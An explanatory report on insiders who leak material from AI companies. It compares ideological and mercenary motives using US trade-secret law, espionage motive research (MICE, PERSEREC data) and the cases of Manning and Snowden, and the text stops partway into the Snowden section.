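# Ideological and mercenary insiders as sources of AI leaks

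## What counts as an insider leak at an AI company?

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep much of their work secret, but their employees and contractors need access to some of it to do their jobs. Sometimes one of these insiders takes confidential material or passes it on. A leak is an insider's unauthorised disclosure of such material, whether to the public or to a single outside recipient such as a rival, a foreign state, a journalist, a regulator or a safety group.

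An ideological insider discloses material mainly to serve a belief or cause, while a mercenary insider takes or discloses it mainly for money, a job, a business or some other personal advantage. Security staff and governments would like to know whether an insider's motive helps predict what that person takes, where it goes and whether anyone notices.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider in *Insider Threat Mitigation* as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors and former staff. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* also includes harm that insiders do through carelessness or accident. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, rates employees who let something slip in casual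 conversation or at a conference as a major risk at AI companies. But accidents have no motive, so only deliberate leaks bear on the question of ideological and mercenary insiders.

### One copied file

Suppose Dana, a research engineer at an AI developer in California, has access to an internal report through her job. The first half explains a cheaper way to train models. The second half describes safety tests in which the resulting model gave dangerous advice about pathogens. The company has not disclosed these results. Dana copies the file without permission. Her legal status depends on who receives it and what she wants to achieve.

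If she takes it to a competitor in return for a better job, she has probably committed theft of trade secrets. Section 1832 of Title 18, part of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, sets a maximum of ten years in prison for this. Prosecutors must show that she knowingly took or copied a trade secret, that she intended someone other than the owner to gain economically, and that she intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) defines a trade secret as information that the owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it. It is no defence that the company still has its own copy of the report. Dana can also be guilty even if the competitor earns nothing from the file, since the offence depends on what she intended.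 The intended beneficiary can be Dana herself, for instance if she plans to found a company based on the method.

If Dana sends the file to a foreign government, the offence becomes economic espionage under section 1831, and the maximum rises to fifteen years and a $5 million fine. Prosecutors no longer have to show any intent to injure her employer. The benefit to the foreign state can be strategic or reputational as well as economic, and it is enough that Dana knew it would follow. Payment makes no difference: a true believer and a paid agent commit the same crime. The recipient does have to be a foreign government, a body under its control or its agent, so a sale to an ordinary private company abroad falls back under section 1832. (Espionage in the everyday sense, spying for another state, is wider than this, and separate statutes deal with classified information.)

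Now suppose Dana thinks the public should know about the failed tests and gives the file to a journalist for free. *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, from an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, states that a person who intends nobody to gain economically cannot be prosecuted for theft of trade secrets. Her employer can still sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the Congressional Research Service points to other federal laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, that may cover the same conduct. If a newspaper printed the training method from the first half of the report, foreign state laboratories would read it too, and section 1831 applies to anyone who acts "knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government". It is unclear whether a court would apply those words to publication. If Dana had instead sold the file to the same newspaper,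 her own profit could count as the economic benefit needed for a theft charge.

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger, and the law protects only some of these reports. Section 1833 gives Dana immunity from trade-secret liability if she discloses the file in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, but it does not excuse breaking into systems to get the material. Someone who reports partly out of spite or in the hope of a reward could have trouble claiming it because of the word "solely".

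California adds its own protections. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the state's general whistleblower law forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected violations to a government agency or to a superior. SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most capable AI models, also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The bill summary at CalMatters says this channel covers good-faith warnings of catastrophic risk as well as breaches of the law. If Dana uses it, there is no leak, because nothing leaves the company. If she goes to a state official, that is a leak her employer did not authorise, but the law may well protect it. Researchers at an outside safety group may be the people she trusts most and the best able to understand the tests, but the federal immunity does not cover disclosures to them, because they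 are neither officials nor her lawyers.

So Dana can act on the same convictions and end up with legal immunity, a lawsuit or a long prison sentence, depending on who receives the leak. This complicates any comparison of ideological and mercenary insiders. A secret sale to one buyer differs from open publication in almost every respect, whatever the source's motive, so it is easy to mistake an effect of the recipient for an effect of the motive.

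### What an AI company has to lose

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. RAND (2024) treated them as the central thing to protect because they are the product of all the expensive inputs: data, research and computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, according to RAND, needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

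Many people would want such a file. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, name potential thieves from amateur hackers to nation-states. States worry specialists most. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank what the field should work on, a national strategy to deter state theft or sabotage of AI assets came first in importance. (Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security, as they disclose, though the ranking came from the people they consulted.)

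Weights lose their exclusive value fairly quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A rival who wants a commercial edge from stolen weights therefore has to use them soon. Someone who wants a model for a harmful purpose has longer, because the model stays just as capable after better ones appear.

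Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and design choices that make AI training or operation better or cheaper. They include ways to clean training data, refine a model after its main training, and run it faster. Findings from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a sense of what such methods are worth. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Over a similar period, the computing power used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year. Together, these gains multiplied effective computing power by about fifteen a year.

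Unlike a stolen model, a stolen method gives the recipient nothing to run on the first day, but it can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards. Using it requires chips, data and good engineers, so a well-equipped rival or a state with its own AI industry would gain most, while a small criminal group would probably have to sell the method on. States short of advanced chips have a particular reason to want it, since better methods partly make up for weaker hardware. As an example of that substitution (not of theft), the RAND study cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched leading American models on several tests with far less computing power for training. The famous figure of $5.6 million for one of its models covers only the final training run, not the earlier research, so it exaggerates how much better methods can reduce the cost.

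An algorithmic secret can keep its value for weeks or for years, until somebody finds a better method or discovers the same one independently. Frontier weights take up terabytes, but the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. If the recipient is a known rival, the owner can seek damages and a court order against using the method, although the rival's engineers will still remember it. Publication weakens the owner's legal position more, because a method that everybody in the industry knows is no longer a trade secret.

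Some AI companies also design their own chips and the systems that link thousands of them together. Competing chipmakers would want these designs, as would states that cannot freely buy the best chips. A design probably keeps its value for a few years, until newer generations overtake it. A thief with suitable computers can start running stolen model weights almost at once, but the recipient of a stolen design still has to manufacture the hardware. An owner who discovers the theft early may therefore have time to go to court before a copied chip exists.

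Records of safety tests and incidents interest regulators, journalists, outside safety researchers and lawyers with a case against the company. Rivals have less use for them, although anyone who wants to misuse a model would want to know how its safeguards failed. California law already requires certain developers to report some of this information. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes how they must send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. A leak reveals the most when a company has left something out of those reports, or when no law required a report. The records stay relevant for as long as people use the model, and they can serve as evidence in court for years afterward.

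Internal plans and messages are the most varied group. A launch date or a price is valuable to a competitor only until the company announces it. A message in which an executive dismisses a safety concern has little commercial value but may interest reporters and courts for a decade. Such a message may not be a trade secret, because trade secret law protects information that has economic value from being secret, and the potential for embarrassment alone does not obviously count as economic value.

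### What a company cannot take back

A leaked memo has its effect when customers, employees or legislators read it and act on what they learn, so deleting it afterwards changes very little. But the company can respond by disputing the contents, supplying the missing context or changing the policy that the memo exposed. A careful journalist can also hold back names and technical details and still report the substance.

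People use model weights by running them repeatedly, and they may never say what for. Bengio and colleagues explain why a public release is permanent. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep a copy or post it elsewhere. The developer cannot monitor those copies or force a repair onto them. Users can also retrain the model on harmful examples to remove its safeguards. For these reasons, RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model once it is public. Journalists can withhold parts of a leaked document, but this doesn't work for weights, which are of little use to anybody with a large part missing.

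When an insider secretly sells model weights to one buyer, the owner still cannot be sure of getting every copy back. But a buyer who paid for an advantage has good reason not to share it, so the number of people who can misuse the model may stay small as long as the buyer keeps the file secure.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two. These were LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024, which leaked through outside users and customers, not the developers' staff.

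The finding still appears to hold in December 2026. In April, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had accessed an unreleased Anthropic model through a system for outside vendors. Such access is very different from possessing the model's weights. In September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies accused six China-based firms of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which copies some of that model's capabilities without taking its weights.

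The lack of any confirmed case of an insider stealing frontier weights is good evidence that no insider has posted a leading closed model's weights on the internet, because thousands of people would have downloaded them and the leak would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against a quiet sale to a state, which neither side would advertise and which the company might never detect or might prefer not to disclose. With no confirmed case to study, evidence about motive has to come from thefts and leaks of other material, and from governments, which have been studying their own spies for far longer.

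## How are insiders' motives classified, and how common is each?

Intelligence officers have long used the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego, to explain why people betray a trust. It seems to have first appeared in print in a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace it to him but think the idea was probably already popular.

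Each letter of MICE covers a range of motives. Money can mean greed or the need to pay a relative's hospital bills. Ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be, such as the communism of the Cambridge Five, Britons who spied for the Soviet Union. Coercion usually means blackmail. Levchenko used "ego" to mean a craving for challenge and adventure, and later writers have also included vanity and revenge.

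MICE is useful to recruiters because they need to know what to offer. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett (2013) writes that the average CIA officer would explain spying with the four MICE motives and would think of money first. By contrast, a list of steps in the training course for American recruiters in the Second World War ended with a warning, in capitals, not to try to buy people. Officers respect agents who act from belief and avoid coerced ones, who tend to be resentful and do as little as they can.

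MICE is less useful for classifying people after the event. Charney (a psychiatrist) and Irvin object that it isn't based on research, and that it encourages people to reduce a complicated life to something like "Ames was greedy". They also think that money and ideology can both be ways to express ego. If that's right, only coercion is clearly separate from the other motives.

The US Defense Department began collecting evidence after the FBI caught John Walker in 1985. Walker, a Navy warrant officer, had spied for the Soviet Union with the help of friends and family. The department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, which built a database of American spies. In 1992 its researchers kept money, ideology and coercion as motives but replaced ego with three narrower ones: disgruntlement or revenge, ingratiation (wanting to please somebody), and thrills or self-importance. Walker's son Michael,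 who belonged to the ring, testified that he spied for the money and to please his father, so his motives fall into two of these categories.

CREST's *FIREPLACES and Informant Motivation* (2024), from a British security research centre, goes further, with ten categories: financial, ideology, revenge, excitement, protection, lifestyle, access, coercion, ego and sentence. The framework is for people who handle informants, so two of its categories have no obvious place in an AI company: "sentence", the hope of a shorter prison term, and "access", which covers criminals who inform in order to learn what the police know. Unlike MICE, the framework separates the kind of motive from its strength and allows for motives that change over time.

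### What a recruiter adds

Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful and wants recruiters to learn RASCLS instead. The letters stand for six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. Roughly, people return favours, defer to those with standing, want what is rare, stick to what they have already agreed to, say yes to people they like, and copy what others do.

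RASCLS describes how one person gets another to act, whatever the second person wants, so it is not really a rival to the lists of motives. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the fourth PERSEREC report on spies, explains how reciprocation works in a recruitment. The recruiter does the target a small favour. The target feels obliged to return it, perhaps with something innocuous, and the exchange can then escalate to more and more sensitive information. The target may never notice that they are acting partly out of obligation, as well as from a need for money or a grudge against a boss.

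Burkett's main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 to sell information for $50,000. He meant to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and made no threats. Cherkashin told Ames that the KGB's one concern was his safety, and that to protect him they needed to know who inside the KGB might expose him to the CIA. Ames wrote down a list of names. Money explains why he went to the embassy, but not why he handed over the list, which he hadn't planned to do.

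RASCLS is less useful when there is no recruiter. Among the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990, 39 of the 66 whose route into espionage is known volunteered. A volunteer decides to spy before meeting anyone who could influence that decision, though a skilled handler can still affect how much the volunteer hands over and for how long.

Journalists can have a similar influence on their sources. Stephen Kim, a North Korea specialist working as a contractor at the State Department, pleaded guilty in 2014 to leaking classified information to James Rosen of Fox News. Kim had told the FBI that Rosen called him brilliant and that he might have succumbed to flattery without knowing it. The prosecutor said Kim acted out of ego and a desire for professional advancement, while Kim's lawyers argued that officials and reporters have such conversations all the time. Cultivating sources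 is an ordinary part of reporting, and Rosen faced no charges, but if Kim's account is accurate, Rosen was part of the reason for the leak.

### What the money meant to Aldrich Ames

Ames went to the embassy to avoid bankruptcy, then spied for nine years and received an estimated $2.7 million. In a 1994 *New York Times* interview, quoted in Wilder's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017), he dismissed the idea that he had acted from moral objections to espionage. Anyone classifying his motive from these facts would choose money.

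But in a later interview, which Herbig quotes, Ames said that the things he could buy with the money mattered less to him than "what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure. Someone filling in the same form from this interview could reasonably write "ego".

Charney's theory fits the second answer. He interviewed three convicted spies who had wanted money: Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen, both of the FBI, and Brian Regan. He concluded that money is usually the surface motive, and that the deeper one, especially in men, is an intolerable sense of personal failure, which they see spying as a way to escape. He also describes ten stages that a spy passes through, from this first motive to the act and beyond.

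Unlike greed alone, the theory explains why a person who has wanted more money for years would suddenly commit a serious crime to get it. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from only three men in prison, who may prefer to describe themselves as wounded rather than greedy. Herbig warns that spies tend to judge their past intentions generously once they are caught, and she gives more weight to evidence from the time of the crime. Terry Thompson, a CIA psychologist who also interviewed convicted spies and quotes Ames's remark, agrees that money has personal meanings but adds that some spies just need cash quickly and cannot plan another way to get it.

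Whether Ames wanted a bigger house or proof of his own worth, he sold secrets for personal advantage, not for a cause. The disagreement about his motive therefore matters little to the distinction between ideological and mercenary insiders.

### What did 209 American spies want?

Herbig's study, the best source of numbers, covers 209 American citizens who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. Courts convicted most of them. There was clear evidence against the rest, who include people who defected, killed themselves or received immunity. PERSEREC's coders worked from newspapers, biographies, court papers and other open sources. Herbig divides the spies into three cohorts by the date they started: 68 in the early Cold War, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards.

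The coders sorted motives into seven categories. Money, coercion and thrills have their ordinary meanings. Divided loyalties means a commitment to another country or cause over the United States. Disgruntlement is resentment, usually over treatment at work. Ingratiation is trying to win someone's favour, often that of a lover, a relative or a handler. Recognition, the term Herbig prefers to "ego", is the wish for reward or standing, such as a better job or a role as expert adviser to someone important.

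When a person had several motives, the coders picked one as primary. The first three columns of figures below give the share of people for whom each motive was the only or primary one, as reported by Herbig. The last column, calculated from her counts, gives the share of the most recent cohort for whom the motive played any part.

| Motive | Main motive, 1947–1979 | Main motive, 1980–1989 | Main motive, 1990–2015 | Any part, 1990–2015 |
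|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% | 33% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% | 27% |

Money leads in every period, but only narrowly in the last, with 25 people against 24 for divided loyalties. Recoding one money case as a loyalty case would reverse the order. Young enlisted men who hoped to make some money, and mostly failed, account for much of the peak in the 1980s. Coercion has almost disappeared. Herbig says this is because Eastern European governments can no longer threaten people's relatives behind the Iron Curtain, and because blackmailers lost much of their power over gay people as attitudes changed.

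Ingratiation and recognition are rarely the main motive, but each played some part for at least a quarter of the recent cohort. Classifying each person under a single motive would miss nearly all of these cases.

### Is it 28%, 37% or 55%?

Money was a motive for about 55% of the recent cohort in Herbig's report. The coders recorded 134 motives for the 67 people who started after 1990, and 37 of those motives were money. Nobody can have the same motive twice, so those 37 motives belong to 37 people. The report's summary states that money was a motive for 28% of the cohort, down from 41% and 45% in the earlier ones, but 28% is the share of motives, not of people.

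Money was at least part of the motive for 60% of people in the first cohort, 78% in the second and 55% in the third. It has become less common since the 1980s, but only slightly less common than in the early Cold War. Money's share of all recorded motives fell from 41% in the first cohort to 28% in the third, but much of that fall reflects an increase in the number of motives coders recorded per person, from about one and a half to two. Each additional motive reduces money's share even if just as many people wanted money.

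Burkett, citing an earlier PERSEREC report, says the share of spies who acted for money rose from 47% to 74% in the 1980s. Herbig's figures are lower, at 44% and 63%, probably because Burkett's include only people with a single motive. In Herbig's data, 20 of the 44 single-motive spies in the first cohort acted for money (45%), as did 26 of the 34 in the second (76%). Of the 22 single-motive spies since 1990, 7 acted for money and 9 out of divided loyalties.

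These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The 55% measures how often money plays a part in a betrayal, and the 37% measures how often it is the main reason. Hardly anyone would need the 28%, which measures neither.

About 60% of the recent cohort volunteered, and 34 of the 50 whose payment is known (68%) received nothing, compared with 35% in the first cohort. Both figures may suggest idealism, but spies who receive nothing have often tried to get paid. Across all three cohorts, 94 spies were unpaid. The authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could pass anything on, and only 24 acted from ideological commitment or divided loyalties and did not seek money.

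Volunteering isn't a sign of ideological conviction either. Herbig lists Brian Orr, a civilian computer engineer at an Air Force laboratory, as a volunteer. After losing his access to a military satellite network and retiring, Orr sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent he believed represented China. He pleaded guilty to keeping stolen government property.

### People with more than one motive

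Mixed motives are the usual case now. In the first cohort 24 of the 68 spies had more than one motive, and in the most recent cohort 45 of the 67 did. (Fuller press coverage may account for some of the increase, since a coder can only record what somebody has written down.)

Herbig's most detailed example is Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer in New Orleans who had emigrated from Taiwan. Kuo collected American military information for a contact who worked for the Chinese government. Herbig ranks his motives as money first, then loyalty to China, then the thrill of leading two lives. One of his sources was Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm. The FBI filmed Kuo putting a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Herbig ranks money as Bergersen's first motive, followed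 by pleasing a generous friend and advancing his career. Both men pleaded guilty, but Bergersen denied that he did it for money and blamed his drinking and gambling.

Bergersen also believed that his information was going to Taiwan, which the United States supports, when it was going to Beijing. Intelligence officers call this deception a false flag. An insider's motive may be a poor guide to who ends up with the material, because the insider can be wrong about the recipient. A false flag could work just as well on an ideological insider. Someone who would never help a foreign state might help a person who claims to be a safety researcher.

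In cases like Bergersen's, the coders judged which motive was strongest, and Herbig admits that this was subjective. In principle, the right test is whether the person would have done nothing without a given motive, but there is rarely enough evidence to tell. The terms "ideological insider" and "mercenary insider" have the same weakness, since both depend on what a person was *mainly* trying to achieve. They fit Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba for over 16 years without a salary from Havana, but they are harder to apply to Kuo, who may never have decided which of his motives mattered most.

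### Where does a leaker's conscience fit?

Divided loyalties is the motive in Herbig's data closest to ideology, but it means loyalty to a second country, which needn't involve any belief about how the world should be run. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement between 1979 and 1985. Kadish took no money at the time, though there are hints that someone looked after him later. At his sentencing in 2009, he told the judge that he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

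The category also includes support for communism and for terrorist groups, which is much closer to the usual meaning of ideology. Herbig's figures don't separate loyalty to a cause from loyalty to a country, so it is unclear how many of the 24 people whose main motive was divided loyalties would count as ideological insiders. Foreign ties were common among them. Of the 30 recent spies for whom divided loyalties played any part, 17 were naturalised citizens and 13 were born in the United States. Herbig cautions against attributing the increase to naturalised citizens alone, because foreign connections had also become more common among American-born spies.

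She also gives a reason to think that part of the increase from 18% to 35% comes from a change in which offences were counted. The study includes offences that earlier PERSEREC reports did not, such as leaks, economic espionage, breaches of export controls and acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. Prosecutors used these charges much more in recent years, and someone who reports on fellow immigrants for a foreign government is likely to have loyalties there.

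Leakers who act from conscience fit badly into the category of divided loyalties. Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer, arrived at Guantánamo Bay in 2004, a week after the Supreme Court ruled that the detainees there could challenge their detention in court. The Pentagon refused to release their names to lawyers who wanted to represent them. In January 2005, on his last day at the base, Diaz put a printout of 551 names inside a valentine card and mailed it anonymously to a civil rights lawyer in New York. A court martial convicted him and sentenced him to six months in prison. Diaz accepted that he had chosen the wrong way to act, but he still believed that the government was treating the detainees illegally, and he saw himself as holding the United States to its own law. Coding his motive as divided loyalties implies that he put something else before his country, which he would dispute.

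Only seven of the 209 people faced prosecution for leaks, including Chelsea Manning. The data exclude Edward Snowden because no court has tried him, and Jack Teixeira because his leaks came after the study ended. Seven people are too few for percentages, but Herbig describes each case, and their motives vary.

Diaz is the clearest case of conscience. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI contract linguist, gave a blogger transcripts of wiretaps on the Israeli embassy, partly because he feared an Israeli attack on Iran. He told the judge he had believed the leak was in the best interests of the American people. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst, thought the government was not taking Iran seriously enough and passed classified information to two pro-Israel lobbyists.

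Kim and Donald Sachtleben, by contrast, do not seem to have been serving a cause. Sachtleben, a retired FBI bomb technician who had returned as a contractor, told an Associated Press reporter about a bomb that the CIA had seized in Yemen. Herbig's impression is that he relished being the expert whom reporters called.

John Kiriakou's motive is disputed. The former CIA officer confirmed on television in 2007 that the agency had used waterboarding, and he later pleaded guilty to revealing a covert officer's identity. Kiriakou has written that he was investigated because he blew the whistle on torture. Herbig thinks he was a talkative man who enjoyed press attention and became a campaigner only afterwards. She cites his ambivalence in the original interview, where he called waterboarding torture but also defended it as fruitful. That counts against a settled conviction in 2007, although a person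 can be ambivalent about a practice and still think the public should know about it.

Perhaps half of these leakers acted mainly from a belief about what the government ought to do. Giving secrets to a reporter for free is weak evidence of ideology, because reporters can offer attention and respect, which some people want more than money.

The study also shows how easily a classification meant to describe the insider can depend on the recipient instead. Samuel Morison sent classified photographs to *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1984. Herbig codes him under espionage and not as a leaker because the magazine was British. If he had sent them to an American magazine for the same reasons, Herbig would presumably have coded him as the eighth leaker.

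### Who is missing from the figures

All of this evidence comes from publicly known cases. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947–2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) lists four groups of spies that an open-source database leaves out: those whose cases are still classified, those the government identified but chose not to prosecute, those who spied in the past undetected, and those who are spying now. Nobody knows how many there are. Wilder notes that many of the spies who were caught had been certain they were too skilled to be.

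Prosecutors' choices also affect the numbers. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of the threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s to new laws and a new willingness to prosecute spies. The government seldom prosecuted leaks before 2009, so the small number of leakers in the data does not show that few officials leaked.

The figures describe only Americans who were caught, so they are not a reliable guide to the motives of everyone who spied. It is hard to judge how this affects the balance between money and ideology. The FBI catches many would-be spies by posing as a buyer, which attracts people who want to sell and lets the FBI record them discussing the price. That should raise the share of cases attributed to money. But paid spies who hide their income well may never appear in the data, which would lower it.

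Herbig coded motives from press reports and court documents, without interviewing the spies. These sources often give the prosecution's or the defendant's account, and each side has an interest in how the motive looks. She uses only simple counts because the numbers are too small for more sophisticated analysis. In the recent cohort, each person accounts for one and a half percentage points.

Many people have the same motives as spies and never spy. About a third of the 209 spies reportedly had trouble with debt, but so do many honest employees. Spying is also very rare among people with access to secrets. Wilder counts 20 arrests in 1984 and 1985 together, both exceptional years for spy cases, while more than 1.2 million Americans held active top secret clearances in 2015. According to Wilder, a motive is never enough, and a person also needs an opportunity, a weakness of character and usually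 a crisis. Herbig records a financial crisis just before the spying in 16 cases, and a conflict at work or with another person in another 16.

### Why employees steal from companies

Most of the 209 cases concern government secrets, and 186 are what Herbig calls classic espionage, in which the spy passes national security information to a foreign power. Moving from one AI company to another is an ordinary career decision, far less drastic than moving from one's own government to a hostile one, and an engineer may see little harm in bringing some work along.

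The best-known research on insiders' motives comes from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies insider crime. In *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), Andrew Moore and colleagues analysed 48 cases and described two types of thief. The "entitled independent" acts alone, often after a disappointment at work, and takes material that they helped create and believe is partly theirs. The "ambitious leader" recruits colleagues to collect material for a larger plan, such as founding a rival business or supplying a foreign organisation.

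Both are mercenary insiders in the sense used here, but unlike Ames, they seldom want to sell the material for cash. They usually want to use it in their next job or in a company of their own. Dana, the engineer who copied a report on cheaper training methods, would be an entitled independent if she took it to a competitor because she had worked on the method and felt her employer had never given her credit. Someone classifying her motive under MICE would have to choose between money and ego. Either category would leave out her sense of ownership, which may be what made the copying feel acceptable to her.

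Government spies are a parallel case. In the 1980s an American intelligence project called Slammer began interviewing imprisoned spies at length. According to Charney and Irvin, its first report found that the spies thought of themselves as special and deserving, and believed they had merely done what others often do. They rarely considered themselves traitors. Most had not thought of spying until they were already in a position of trust, so checking their motives at hiring would have found nothing.

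Many of the thefts in the CERT cases happened close to the employee's resignation. Shaw, Fischer and Rose, in a 2009 PERSEREC report that Herbig summarises, write that insiders in general often steal from an organisation or damage it as they leave, especially if they are forced out but also when they go voluntarily. This timing suits someone who wants material for their next job, because they have no use for it until they have that job and will lose access on their last day. A person with a moral objection to a project has no reason to wait for a job offer, although Diaz also acted just before he lost his access.

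The CERT research cannot show how many company insiders are mercenary and how many are ideological. Moore and colleagues studied theft of intellectual property, so employees who gave safety records to journalists would rarely appear among their cases. Herbig's data covers both kinds of insider, but it includes few company employees and only seven leakers.

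## Were Snowden, Manning and Teixeira driven by ideology?

The evidence that ideology drove the leaks is strong for Chelsea Manning, fairly strong for Edward Snowden and weak for Jack Teixeira, although none of the three sold anything. All were Americans in their twenties or younger when they began sharing secrets, and all held top secret clearances.

### Manning

Manning, then known as Bradley, was an Army intelligence analyst who deployed to a base near Baghdad in late 2009. She had unlimited access to two military databases of reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, which thousands of other people also used. She also had access to a large collection of State Department cables, which a captain had encouraged the analysts to read.

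In February 2013 Manning pleaded guilty to some of the charges and read a long explanation to the court. *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O'Brien, 2013) is a transcript of it. She had first copied the war reports as a backup, because the computers in Iraq kept crashing. A few weeks later, on leave in Maryland, she decided that the public should see them. She thought American forces had become obsessed with capturing and killing people on lists, and she hoped the reports would "spark a domestic debate on the role of the military and our foreign policy".

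Manning gave separate reasons for the later leaks. One leak was a video of an American helicopter crew killing a group of people in Baghdad, including two Reuters employees. Reuters had asked the military for the video without success. Another leak was a set of files on detainees at Guantánamo Bay, many of whom she believed to be innocent or unimportant.

Prosecutors at Manning's court martial called her a traitor who wanted notoriety. They also alleged that in November 2009, within weeks of arriving in Iraq, she had leaked a video of an airstrike in Afghanistan. If she leaked it that early, she could hardly have lost faith in the war through months of reading reports about it. Manning said she sent the video the following spring, and the judge acquitted her on that count.

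Her statement also describes a lonely person. She had no close friends in her section, and her roommate was uncomfortable with her perceived sexuality. Her boyfriend seemed distant when she visited him on leave, shortly before she first tried to give the reports away. She talked online almost every day with a contact at WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. She called him Nathaniel and thought he was probably the site's founder, Julian Assange, or a colleague. She later realized that the friendship had meant more to her than to him. On 8 May 2010, after an altercation, the Army removed her from the secure room where she worked.

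Manning had sent WikiLeaks almost everything before the altercation, so it cannot explain the leaks. The isolation behind it might explain some of them. For example, before she copied the Guantánamo files, she asked Nathaniel whether they would be useful to anyone. But she had sent the war reports before their friendship began, and she told the court that nobody at WikiLeaks had pressed her for more.

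Herbig would be wary of a statement that a defendant prepared for a judge. Manning's writing from 2010 is better evidence, and it agrees with her statement. In a note she sent with the war reports, she described them as revealing the true nature of modern warfare. In private chats that May, before her arrest, she said that a more malicious person could have sold the material to Russia or China, but that she hadn't because she thought it belonged to the public. Loneliness may have made her readier to act, but it doesn't explain why she chose those documents or why she didn't sell them.

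Manning leaked roughly 700,000 documents, mostly war reports and about 250,000 diplomatic cables. They could easily have gone to someone other than WikiLeaks, because her motive stayed the same throughout and the recipient depended on who responded. She first phoned *The Washington Post*, but the woman who answered didn't seem to take her seriously. She then left a message at *The New York Times*, and nobody called back. Bad weather kept her from visiting the offices of *Politico*. WikiLeaks was therefore her fourth choice. She had meant to give the helicopter video to Reuters, but changed her mind when WikiLeaks published a cable about Iceland within hours of receiving it.

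Manning chose the video and the Iceland cable individually, but nobody could have read all of the war reports or the cables before sending them, so she relied on general rules. She considered the war reports stale after two or three days, and the cables carried a label that allowed wide distribution within the government. She admitted that the cables were the only documents she had not been certain were harmless. In her note to WikiLeaks, she suggested waiting 90 to 100 days before publishing the war reports and claimed that they no longer contained anything that identified sources. But the Afghan reports that WikiLeaks published in July 2010 named Afghans who had helped American forces. WikiLeaks and its partner newspapers at first released the cables in batches, with many names removed, but in September 2011 WikiLeaks published the whole set unredacted.

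The Army caught Manning through a tip rather than its own monitoring. She confided in Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had never met, and he told the authorities, who arrested her in late May 2010. The judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy, convicted her on most of the other charges and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence, and she left prison in May 2017.

### Snowden

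Snowden worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. From the spring of 2012 he was a systems administrator for Dell in Hawaii, where his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. A year later he became an analyst with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. The new job gave him access to more documents, and he later told the *South China Morning Post* that he had taken it to get that access.

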